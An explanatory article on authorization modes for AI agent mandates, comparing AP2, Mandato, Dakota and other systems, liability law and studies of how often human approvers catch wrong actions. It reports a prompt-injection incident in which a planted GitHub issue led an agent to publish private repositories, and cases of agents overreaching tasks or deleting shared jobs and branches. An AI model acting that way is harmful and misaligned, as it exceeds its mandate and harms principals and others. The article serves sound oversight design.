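# Automatic, review and review-above-cap modes for AI agent mandates

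## What is an agent mandate, and what does its authorization mode decide?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions such as buying goods, paying invoices, changing files or restarting servers. An agent mandate is a recorded permission, usually digitally signed, that lets a named agent take certain actions for a person or organisation, called the principal, within stated limits and dates. The idea is much older than AI agents, and *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design for a system that polices agents' actions, models the record on the Italian civil-law contract of mandate, in which one person acts in the name and on behalf of another. Lawyers and auditors already know what scope, delegation and revocation mean in that setting, although Racioppi concedes that the legal reading is not settled doctrine.

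A mandate limits what an agent may do, and its authorization mode decides whether anyone reviews an action before it runs. In automatic mode, every action that passes the mandate's checks runs without another human decision. In review mode, every action waits until the required approvers, who are set separately, accept it. In review-above-cap mode, actions up to a set amount, the review cap, run automatically, and larger ones wait for approval. A mandate may also have a hard ceiling, and actions above it fail in every mode.

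Suppose a company's purchasing agent pays suppliers under a mandate with a review cap of $1,000 per payment and a hard ceiling of $5,000 a month. The agent submits three proposals (exact actions that have not yet run) for payments of $300, $900 and $1,400. Automatic mode runs all three, review mode holds all three, and review-above-cap mode runs the first two and holds the $1,400 payment. If an approver accepts that payment, the month's total comes to $2,600, which leaves $2,400. A further payment of $2,500 would then fail in every mode, and no approver acting under this mandate could allow it. The ceiling applies to the month's total, while the cap applies to each payment separately. The cap has no effect in automatic or review mode, where the amount of a payment doesn't determine whether it is held.

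The execution point, a trusted, deterministic component, applies these limits by checking each action against the mandate and then carrying it out or refusing it. The agent should not do this itself, because text that a language model reads while working can steer what it does next. In Racioppi's design, no model output enters the decision. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification of an open protocol that Google launched for purchases by agents, likewise requires every verifying party to do its checks in deterministic code. The merchant checks that the agent may buy these items, the provider of the payment credential (and the card network, where there is one) checks that it may pay, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the credential fits this purchase. The execution point may therefore be several companies rather than one program.

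The agent must have no way around the checks, wherever they are placed. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that spend cryptocurrency, explicitly assumes this. Its guarantee is void if an agent can call the signing functions without going through the policy engine.

### Reach, coverage and waiting

Three easily confused questions come up whenever an agent tries to act: whether the agent can access the resource at all (reach), whether the mandate covers the action (coverage), and whether the action must wait for a person (waiting).

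Many agents today have access to systems but no mandate limiting how they use it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how coding agents inherit the keys and access tokens in a developer's environment, each usable from any machine for anything it permits. In one 2025 incident, someone planted a malicious issue in a public code repository on GitHub. An agent read it, opened private repositories and published their contents. A single token covered every repository the user could access, so the agent broke no technical limit. A mandate confined to the public repository would have given an execution point grounds to refuse access to the private ones.

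What an agent can access is also separate from whether it must wait for approval. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Its documentation, *Run Modes*, distinguishes permissions (can the agent reach this resource?) from run modes (should it ask before acting?), and the agent needs both to act on cloud infrastructure. An earlier version of the documentation describes what happens when the agent lacks permission to make a change. In review mode, it asks once for consent to the change and once for temporary access, while in autonomous mode it asks only for access. A person may therefore get a prompt from an agent in autonomous mode, but approving it only grants temporary access and doesn't involve reviewing the change.

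That leaves coverage and waiting, which are the hardest to keep apart because both seem to be about permission. AP2's *Agent Authorization* treats the grant of a mandate and the authorization of an action as separate steps: the user approves the mandate on a trusted screen, and later the party receiving a request challenges the agent to prove that the mandate allows it. Ganesan's design goes further and gives every signed request two flags, one for an action within the mandate and one for an action that a human has specifically approved. A routine code push might carry only the mandate flag, while publishing a package would carry both. The receiving service checks the mandate in every case and looks for the human approval where the mandate or local policy demands it, so approval never stands in for coverage. (Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.)

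A principal can approve an action outside the mandate without expanding the mandate itself. *Provable Authority* (2026), another protocol design, gives the example of an employee, Jane, who delegates payments to an agent with limits of $5,000 and $25,000. The agent then prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. It may propose the payment, but Jane and a second approver must both approve that exact transaction. Their approval does not change the agent's standing delegation. In the purchasing example, the company could pay a $6,000 invoice in the same way. It would be acting on its own authority, with the agent as a messenger, and the agent's ceiling would stay at $5,000.

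Not every system draws this line. Wang's general rule sends an action to the owner's device for approval if it fails any of eight policy checks, including the budget and the list of permitted addresses. An overspend therefore goes to the owner for a decision instead of being refused. However, Wang's proposed tests also count transactions that the policy engine blocks outright, so the boundary is not entirely clear. ACTEX's *Setting up agent spend controls*, a guide to a commercial product for limiting agents' spending, describes a purchase from a merchant not on the approved list as blocked in one passage and held for a person to review in another. The difference matters to the principal because, if every action the mandate doesn't cover can become a request, the mandate limits only what the agent does unattended, and the agent can do anything else that an approver is persuaded to allow.

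A pause for approval also has to be built into an agent. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that an unattended agent will still pause for a prompt before doing anything risky. Coding tools come with such prompts, but a developer building a new system has to write the approval step.

### The permit, escalate or deny rule

Racioppi's *Mandato* most exactly defines the relation between what a mandate covers and when the agent must wait for approval. In it, a mandate contains an identifier, the principal, the agent, a set of grants, conditions on context (such as time of day or declared purpose), a validity period, rules for delegating authority, and the principal's signature. Each grant has four parts, written (τ, Π, κ, q). The tool name τ identifies a tool the agent may call. The constraints Π limit the call's details,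 such as the range for an amount. The oversight class κ is auto, confirm or forbid. The optional quota q sets a limit such as a cap on total payments.

When the agent calls a tool, the execution point first looks for grants that match. A grant matches if the signatures verify, the call falls within the validity period and the conditions, the tool is the named one, every constraint holds and the quota has room. The decision then follows:

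- permit, if a matching grant is marked auto;
- escalate to a person, if a matching grant is marked confirm;
- deny in every other case, including a match marked forbid and no match at all.

Coverage comes first and waiting second. A payment that breaches a constraint never reaches the person at the console, because no grant matches it.

In the purchasing example, a payment grant marked auto gives automatic mode, and the same grant marked confirm gives review mode. Review above cap needs two grants, one marked auto for amounts up to $1,000 and one marked confirm for amounts above that. Taken in the order printed, the rule permits a call as soon as any auto grant matches, so an auto grant with no upper amount would silently override the confirm grant beside it. It would also override a forbid grant, which will surprise anyone used to systems in which prohibitions take precedence. The monthly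 ceiling is also hard to set, because each quota belongs to a single grant and the definition has no counter that two grants share. With a $5,000 quota on each grant, the agent could spend $10,000 in a month. Splitting the $5,000 between them would fix in advance how much the company may spend on large payments and how much on small ones.

Putting the oversight class inside the signed mandate still has an advantage. The principal chooses the class, which a developer might otherwise do while designing a screen, and the signature records who decided that a type of action could run unattended. Racioppi connects this to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. If the agent delegates part of its task to another agent, the sub-mandate may not change confirm to auto.

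*Mandato* describes a system under construction and sets targets but reports no measurements. For automatic decisions, the checks should add a delay of no more than 5% of a tool's typical run time in 95% of calls. Racioppi also plans to record how long people take to confirm an escalated action and how often they give up. This is probably the more important test, because oversight is of little use if staff learn to bypass it. Whatever the results, the rule limits an agent's authority but doesn't check its judgment, so a $900 payment for the wrong goods passes if every constraint holds.

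### Other names for the same modes

Products use different names for these modes. Microsoft calls one of its modes "review", and Wang has automatic, review and biometric tiers, but no published system appears to use "review above cap" as a label. The three names are therefore best read as descriptions. The table compares them with the terms used in four systems, including one not yet discussed. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* documents a beta feature of its software-development platform that lets administrators decide how agents may use each tool.

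| System | Automatic | Review | Review above cap | Where the match is inexact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Autonomous (Human Not Present) | Direct (Human Present) | None | In direct mode the user approves the purchase itself, with no standing mandate behind it |
| ACTEX | Autopilot | Suggest | Delegate | An approval threshold can pause payments in autopilot as well |
| Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent | Autonomous | Review | None | Review holds only operations on Azure infrastructure; emails and Teams posts go ahead |
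| GitLab | Always Allow | Always Ask | None | Administrators set the mode tool by tool, with no reference to amounts |

ACTEX comes closest to having all three. Its guide sets an approval threshold of $250 in one example and a limit of $500 per transaction in another. With both in force in delegate mode, a $200 payment runs, a $300 payment waits for approval and a $600 payment fails. Once the monthly limit is reached, ACTEX holds further payments until the next cycle begins instead of rejecting them.

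AgentPay, a smaller vendor, calls the same design "hybrid mode". Its *Policy cookbook* describes issuing a payment card automatically below a threshold, $20 in its example, and queuing requests at or above it, with a maximum of $50 per card. If the limit were $1,000, a payment of exactly $1,000 would wait under AgentPay's rule but run automatically under a cap that sends only larger amounts to review.

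Defaults can also change while the mode names stay the same. In Microsoft's earlier documentation, the agent-wide setting was a maximum, so an agent set to review could not run any task autonomously. In the newer version, it is a fallback for tasks with no mode of their own, and incident response plans now start in autonomous mode instead of review. A company that wrote its internal policy around the word "review" would need to check the new documentation.

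### How AP2 reached its present form

AP2 is the most fully specified of these systems and has already changed its vocabulary once. Google announced it on 16 September 2025, according to AP2's home page. Google's launch post for developers, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*, presented two signed records, the Intent Mandate and the Cart Mandate. According to AP2's original documentation, the Intent Mandate held the conditions under which an agent could buy in the user's absence, and the Cart Mandate held the user's approval of an exact basket and price. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 to it and that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would develop the payment specifications. Google's own announcement, *We’re donating Agent Payments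 Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, came with version 0.2, which added payments that an agent completes alone on pre-approved instructions. This version replaced the Intent and Cart Mandates with a Checkout Mandate and kept a separate Payment Mandate. Each of these two mandates has an open form that states constraints and a closed form tied to one transaction. Version 0.2 was still the documented version on 20 November 2026, when *ActWithin* (2026), a study of wrong payments in batches that people delegate to agents, took it as a starting point.

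## What happens when an action runs automatically?

In automatic mode, a person approves a rule in advance rather than each action. When a company's purchasing agent pays a $300 invoice, nobody looks at that invoice. Software applies the mandate to each payment, and someone may have approved that mandate weeks earlier.

Banks have long offered something similar. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules on electronic payments, describes a "preauthorized" transfer as one that the consumer authorizes in advance and that recurs at roughly regular intervals without further action from the consumer. Its example is a monthly bill payment to a set payee. An agent told to buy shoes when they get cheap enough has more discretion, because it chooses when to buy and possibly where.

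The main advantage of automatic mode is that the agent can act when the user can't. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives two typical tasks: buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, and buying two concert tickets near the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available. If the agent had to wait for the user's approval, the price might rise again or the concert might sell out. Automatic mode also means fewer interruptions. Dakota's *Agentic Payments Quickstart*, a guide to a platform where agents can arrange payments in digital currency, describes seven monthly payments of 10 USDC (a token worth about a dollar) that need only one signature. These examples come from the systems' designers, who give no figures on how much time or money users save.

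### AP2's autonomous flow

AP2's *Flow Examples* shows how the open and closed forms of the Checkout and Payment Mandates fit together when the user is away:

1. The user gives the agent a task. The agent drafts both open mandates and tells the user what it understands the purchase to be.
2. A trusted surface, meaning a screen with no language model behind it, shows the drafts to the user, confirms the user's identity (with a fingerprint, for example) and signs them. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, which lets others check the agent's signatures, so a thief who copies a mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. The open Payment Mandate also contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate. A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if the data changes, and this one ties the permission to pay to one shopping task. The user can now leave.
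3. The agent fills a cart. The merchant signs a record of the exact checkout and asks for a mandate.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this purchase and signs them with its private key. Further hashes tie them to the merchant's checkout and to the open mandates.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It checks the signatures and constraints and, if everything passes, creates a payment token for this purchase.
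6. The merchant receives the token along with the open and closed Checkout Mandates. It compares the closed one with the current cart, checks every constraint in the open one and starts the payment.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment and the checkout belong together. It then signs a payment receipt, and the merchant signs a checkout receipt.

When the user is present to approve a purchase directly, the user signs the closed mandates that verifiers receive. In the autonomous flow, the agent signs them, and verifiers trust the agent's key only because the user signed an open mandate containing it. AP2 also allows a simpler arrangement in which the company that provides the agent signs the open mandates after obtaining the user's consent. Verifiers then have to decide whether to trust each such company.

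In AP2's sample records, an open Payment Mandate lets an agent spend up to $200 at a shop called Demo Merchant and expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds after the mandate is created, the agent issues a closed mandate to pay the shop $199. An hour is plenty for buying goods that are already available, but waiting for a price drop could take weeks. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. Because some mandates will still be long-lived, the documentation also recommends that agents let users manage active mandates and notify them of purchases, even automatic ones.

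A receipt names the party that issued it, records success or an error, and contains a hash of the closed mandate it was issued for. Verifiers must also return a receipt for a rejection. After a success, the agent stores the receipt with the open and closed mandates and narrows the open one, often so far that the agent can't use it again. In a dispute, anyone holding the records can recompute the hashes and establish what the user signed and what the merchant accepted. AP2 doesn't define the dispute process, including how long anyone must keep the records.

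Receipts also help stop an agent from using the same permission twice. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. This rule relies on the agent to obey it, which is a weakness because AP2's threat model treats every language model as a potential attacker. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* therefore requires that the model be unable to tamper with receipts. The implementation advice is to have deterministic code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to.

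### The constraints

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints on payments. These four do most of the work:

| Constraint | When a payment passes | AP2's example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The amount is no more than the maximum, no less than any minimum, and in the right currency | $10.00 to $100.50 |
| Budget | This payment and all earlier ones under the mandate come to no more than the total | $1,000 |
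| Allowed payees | The payee is on the list | One named shop |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the agent has not used up its number of payments | Monthly, at most 12 times |

The others restrict the card or account, the company that initiates the payment, the date, and the checkout the payment belongs to. A budget is harder to enforce than an amount range because someone has to keep a running total.

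The Checkout Mandate has its own constraints. One sample allows a single pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, in one size, from one merchant. The merchant and the credential provider each see only the constraints relevant to the purchase.

Even a simple limit needs an exact definition. The specification defines the amount range in whole cents, so the sample maximum of 20000 means $200. But its short example for the same constraint uses 100.50, which isn't a whole number. A program that read 20000 as dollars would raise the limit a hundredfold, and every signature would still be valid.

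### Why an unknown constraint must fail

Developers can add a new constraint to AP2 by defining its name, its data fields and how to evaluate it. A travel company might define one for refundable fares. Sooner or later, a user will sign a mandate containing that constraint, and the agent will present the mandate to an airline whose software doesn't recognize the constraint.

AP2 requires a verifier to treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as failed. Many data formats instead let programs skip fields they don't recognize, so that old software can read new files. If AP2 allowed this, the airline would check the price and the dates, ignore the refund condition and sell a non-refundable ticket under a mandate that ruled it out. Users who wrote detailed limits would lose them without knowing.

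The airline returns an "unresolved constraint" error, which means the verifier either doesn't recognize a constraint or can't tell whether the purchase complies, but the purchase can still go through. The agent may bring the user back to approve the exact ticket, and the user then signs the closed mandates in place of the agent. The specification doesn't provide this option if the signatures don't verify or the mandate doesn't allow the purchase. A merchant that can't handle mandates returns a different error, which can send the user to an ordinary checkout.

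AP2's autonomous flow can send a purchase back to the user for approval if it has an unusual condition, regardless of its size or risk. A $15 purchase with such a condition can need approval while a $900 one with familiar conditions goes through. A merchant can also require the user to return if it isn't sure what would satisfy the request, for instance because the user didn't ask for a specific product. Both cases reduce the benefit of automatic mode, since a user who is asleep when the tickets go on sale may still miss them. New constraints will therefore help users only as merchants and payment companies learn to evaluate them.

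### Dakota's check at the time of payment

AP2 ties a payment to a mandate when the agent signs the closed form. Dakota's *Agentic Payments*, the documentation for a product in early access, describes a looser arrangement in which the customer signs mandates and the agent or another program schedules payments, but nobody links the two. When a payment falls due, Dakota's platform looks for an active mandate that covers it, and the payment fails if there isn't one.

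A Dakota mandate applies to one signing key, usually the agent's. It sets the currency, the maximum per payment, the permitted recipients and the limits for each calendar week or month. Dakota calls these limits caps, but they are hard ceilings in the sense used here, because a payment that exceeds one fails instead of going to a reviewer. A second recognized signer must approve the mandate, and the agent can never approve its own. Nobody can edit a mandate later, so a customer who wants to allow more has to sign an additional one.

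One advantage of checking late is that if the customer revokes a mandate on Monday, it can't cover a payment due on Tuesday, even one scheduled months earlier. Late checks can also catch duplicates. Dakota's *Agentic Payment Examples* describes weekly payments to one company, where the platform would refuse an accidental second payment in the same week because the mandate allows only one.

The disadvantage is that customers also discover problems late. When someone schedules a payment, Dakota checks the wallet, the destination and the dates, but not whether any mandate covers it. Customers can therefore schedule a payment before they sign a mandate, and if they forget to sign, they find out when the payment fails on its due date.

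A new mandate also covers every waiting payment that fits it, including ones the signer has forgotten. Suppose a customer signs a mandate for one payment a month to Alice, up to 100 USDC, intending it for rent. An old scheduled payment of 80 USDC to Alice for something else is still waiting and falls due first. It goes out under the new mandate and uses up the month's allowance, so the rent payment fails. AP2 makes this mix-up less likely because its permission to pay refers to a particular shopping task. Dakota's rule covers who gets paid, how much and how often, but has no field for what the payment is for.

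### A valid ticket that the buyer can't use

If the execution point works properly and the agent cannot bypass it, automatic mode guarantees that every action satisfies the written rule, but not that the action is what the principal wanted. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, published by the US law firm Goodwin in June 2026, gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all the user's specifications but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

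Suppose the traveller had signed a mandate for one ticket to a given city on a given date, from any of three airlines, for at most $600. The agent finds this connection for $540. The airline, date, destination and price all meet the mandate's terms, and both signatures are valid. The merchant and the payment processor return receipts marked as successful, but the traveller's ticket is very likely useless.

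A minimum connection time would have prevented this, but only if the traveller had thought of it, someone had defined a constraint for it and the airline's software could evaluate it. Nobody can list every such condition in advance. AP2's concert example has the same problem. The $1,000 limit is easy to turn into a constraint, but "close to the main stage" can become one only if someone lists the acceptable seats before they go on sale. Otherwise the agent has to judge which seats are close enough, and none of the verifiers checks its judgment.

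AP2's security guidance allows for an agent choosing badly and relies on constraints to keep the worst-case financial and logical impact "strictly bounded". That is fair for the payment itself, since the traveller can't lose more than $600 on the ticket, but less convincing for the consequences, because no constraint in the mandate limits the losses from a missed meeting, a night in an airport hotel or a last-minute replacement flight.

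The gap grows over time. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes formal permission from substantive consent, because the user grants standing authority once and nobody later re-examines the purpose of the payments or their combined effect. It also argues that an agent can exceed the user's intentions by splitting or repeating payments, each of them valid. This seems overstated about amounts, since AP2's budget and Dakota's weekly limits both count earlier payments, but it is more persuasive about purpose. A monthly payment for a service the user no longer needs will pass every check until the mandate expires or someone cancels it.

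The same weakness matters if an attacker gains control of the agent. AP2 assumes that developers can't reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message redirect an agent, so the rule has to limit a hijacked agent as well as one that makes mistakes. At its widest, a Dakota mandate can permit payments to any address, and the documentation's example allows 5 USDC at a time and 20 USDC a week. Anyone able to schedule payments in the agent's name could take 20 USDC every week, and each payment would be valid. Dakota advises tight limits for such mandates. A principal choosing automatic mode should set the limits at what they could afford to lose if the agent is hijacked or makes mistakes, which may be well below what they expect it to spend when it works properly.

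### Who bears the loss?

For US payments, Goodwin separates a user's dispute with the bank from one with the platform that supplies the agent. It considers the user's legal position against the bank largely settled and mostly unfavorable.

If the traveller paid for the ticket by debit card, the analysis starts with the CFPB's interpretation. Under that interpretation, a consumer who gives someone a card or other means of access, along with authority to make transfers, is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority, unless the consumer has already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB's examples are a family member and a co-worker, and Goodwin applies the same reasoning to an AI agent. On this view, the traveller would have no claim against the bank even if the agent had ignored the mandate altogether.

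The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who initiated it obtained the card or other means of access through fraud or robbery. Prompt injection doesn't fit either case well, because the attacker may never obtain the card details and may only influence an agent that legitimately has them.

Credit cards leave more room to dispute a payment. Goodwin explains that US rules count a payment as authorized if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the cardholder can still dispute goods or services that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice the merchant then bears the loss. The traveller might try this, although the airline sold exactly the flight it described. Goodwin expects some consumers who simply regret a purchase to claim that it was not delivered as agreed.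 Large merchants may be able to pass the risk to the agent platform by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. A merchant with too many disputes can lose its payment processor.

Companies have less protection. A company and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for the company's payment orders. If the bank follows it in good faith, an order generally binds the company even when nobody authorized it.

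The dispute that Goodwin finds unresolved is between the user and the platform. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition of the mandate, and the platform could answer that the agent met every condition the traveller selected. The dispute would be decided case by case under general legal principles, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. AP2's signed mandates and receipts would be good evidence of what the traveller approved, but they can't settle whether an unwritten condition applied. Complying with the card networks' rules doesn't settle it either. Visa, for example, requires platforms to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect it and keep records, but Goodwin notes that a platform that does all this can still face claims from users.

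In the United Kingdom, payment providers generally bear the loss from unauthorized transactions, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorized any single payment, so it is unclear which payments would count as unauthorized. Malcolm Dowden, an AI law expert at the firm, sees the core issue as deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority, whether because the agent hallucinated or because it was pursuing its goal. The government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, published on 14 July 2026, asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for payments by agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*

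In the meantime, Goodwin advises platforms to state how much discretion the agent has over anything the user left unspecified, and to make sure that a withdrawal of authority takes effect before the next transaction. It says that requiring users to read and accept the merchant's terms before every purchase would reduce the risk more than relying on the main conditions alone, but would make the product less attractive. It instead recommends that platforms pause and ask for confirmation only when the merchant or amount is unusual or the payment method is new.

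## Which actions should wait for a reviewer, and how often does review catch a mistake?

There is reason to make an action wait for a reviewer if it could lose a lot of money, can't be undone, pays someone new, affects people outside the arrangement, or rests on an unclear instruction. These reasons include Goodwin's grounds for pausing a payment.

The possible loss can differ from the amount on the invoice. Deleting the only copy of a customer list has no price attached, but it may put more at risk than a $2,000 payment to a supplier who gives refunds. A new payee matters because anyone who deceives or hijacks an agent usually needs the money to reach an account they control. For the same reason, a familiar supplier with new bank details should count as a new payee.

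Unclear instructions and harm to outsiders often go together. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a user who told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared cluster of computers, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

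*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. AWS warns that treating every action alike either severely delays routine work or lets a serious action through. It also recommends automatically filtering out requests that break policy before they reach a person, and setting a time limit after which a request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

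The "notify" tier amounts to automatic mode with a message sent promptly to the operator. It prevents a loss only if the operator can still undo the action when the message arrives, so it suits a change to a shared calendar better than a bank transfer.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Tiers don't define where "high-risk" begins, but a simple calculation helps set that threshold. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action runs, d the share of wrong actions that review stops, and c the cost of one review. That cost includes the approver's time, the delay, and good actions refused by mistake.

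Without review, the expected loss per action is pL. With review, the wrong actions that slip through still cost (1 − d)pL on average, and every action costs a further c. Review therefore pays when

p × d × L > c, or equivalently L > c / (p × d).

Suppose one action in 200 is wrong (p = 0.5%), review stops 70% of wrong actions (d = 70%), and each review costs $3.50. The break-even loss is $3.50 / (0.005 × 0.7), or $1,000. In the purchasing example, if a wrong payment loses the full amount, reviewing the $300 payment saves $1.05 on average and reviewing the $1,400 payment saves $4.90, so only the larger payment justifies the $3.50 review. If approvers catch half as many mistakes (d = 35%), the break-even loss doubles to $2,000 and the $1,400 payment should also run without review.

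The cost of wrongly refused actions can easily make up most of c. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. With the most effective of four displays, the median decision took 33 seconds, and the volunteers refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests. At $60 an hour, 33 seconds of an approver's time costs 55 cents. If each wrongly refused payment costs $20 to sort out, a refusal rate of 17 in 120 adds $2.83 per review. The rate in practice is probably lower, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which would make reviewers more suspicious.

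The usual grounds for review fit into the formula. L is higher for actions that are large or hard to reverse, since the loss from a reversible action is only the cost of reversing it. A new payee or a vague instruction raises p. Harm to outsiders belongs in L, although a principal who won't have to pay for it may be tempted to leave it out. The rule compares averages, so a company that one bad payment could ruin has reason to review more actions than it would under the rule alone.

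Both p and d vary. If an agent has paid the same supplier correctly for a year, p may be close to zero for that supplier. But if someone hijacks the agent, most of what it proposes could be wrong. An attacker will also try to make each request look ordinary, which lowers d when p is highest. The value of d depends on the approver too, who may check the sixtieth request of the day less carefully than the first.

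### How often do people catch a wrong action?

Approval rates don't show how often reviewers catch mistakes. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate doesn't prove users are careless, because if only one action in 200 is wrong, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.5%. To measure d, researchers have to know which actions are wrong, so they usually plant the wrong actions themselves.

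*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

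The rate varied widely between actions. These participants stopped the assistant 79% of the time when it tried to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of the time when it tried to phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many may have welcomed the call. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, whether or not the participant minded, so 59.6% may understate how often people stop something they would object to. On the other hand, the day was fictional and the participants had no money or privacy of their own at stake.

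In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers stopped between 45% (with a plain prompt) and 76% (with the best display) of unsafe requests.

Anthropic found much lower rates. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

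The frequency of bad requests probably explains part of the gap. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, and half the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command among routine ones, which is closer to real work. But they were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative it compared with human review.

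The table shows what these rates would mean for the break-even loss, keeping p at 0.5% and c at $3.50.

| Study and reviewers | Wrong actions stopped (d) | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, volunteers | 45% to 76%, depending on the display | $1,560 to $920 |
| Yan, people approving every action | 59.6% | $1,170 |
| Anthropic, paid testers, all sessions | 13.6% | $5,150 |
| Anthropic, paid testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | $14,000 |

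None of these reviewers was an accountant approving supplier payments. Someone who sees six requests a day and knows the suppliers may do much better than 13.6%. Still, a company that assumes 70% without testing it could easily be wrong by a factor of five. It could test its approvers by occasionally sending them fake invoices that can't be paid and counting how many they accept.

Approvers' confidence is not a reliable measure of how many mistakes they catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they often failed to produce the specific evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they found varied widely. Yan's participants also reported a high sense of control in every version of the experiment, including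 the one that let the most overreach through.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after many approval requests. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who got through the most prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

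If the catch rate d falls as requests multiply, reviewing small payments makes the review of large ones worse. Suppose an approver sees ten payments of $10,000 a day and catches 17% of the wrong ones. If the error rate p is 0.5%, review saves an average of $85 a day and costs $35. The company then adds 90 payments of $100 a day, and the catch rate falls to 5% for all payments. Review now saves about $27 a day and costs $350. Reviewing the small payments saves only about $2 of that, and the saving on the large ones has fallen from $85 to $25.

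People also respond to frequent requests by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear (some cases had both problems). These reports can't show how often review fails, because people don't file reports when it works, but they show that an agent with an approval step may still take actions that nobody has reviewed.

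A long record of approvals is weak evidence that a type of action is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. A system that learns what to allow from past approvals could turn approvals given for those reasons into a standing rule.

Sending reviewers fewer requests doesn't necessarily make them more attentive, however. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model let eight of the 18 actions run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the group asked about all 18. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for participants to get tired.

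Another group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Overall, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than that group. Yan can't say why they approved more, and the comparison covers only actions they had chosen to be asked about. But the result is a warning to principals who choose review as a cautious middle option. No task required reading bank records or private messages, so "never" would have stopped every case of it without disrupting any task, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

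### Claude Code's auto mode

If people catch so few mistakes in routine requests, a model might catch more. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a model reviewer on 24 March 2026. Auto mode became generally available in July and the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans in August. A second model reviews many of the actions before they run, so auto mode differs from a mandate's automatic mode.

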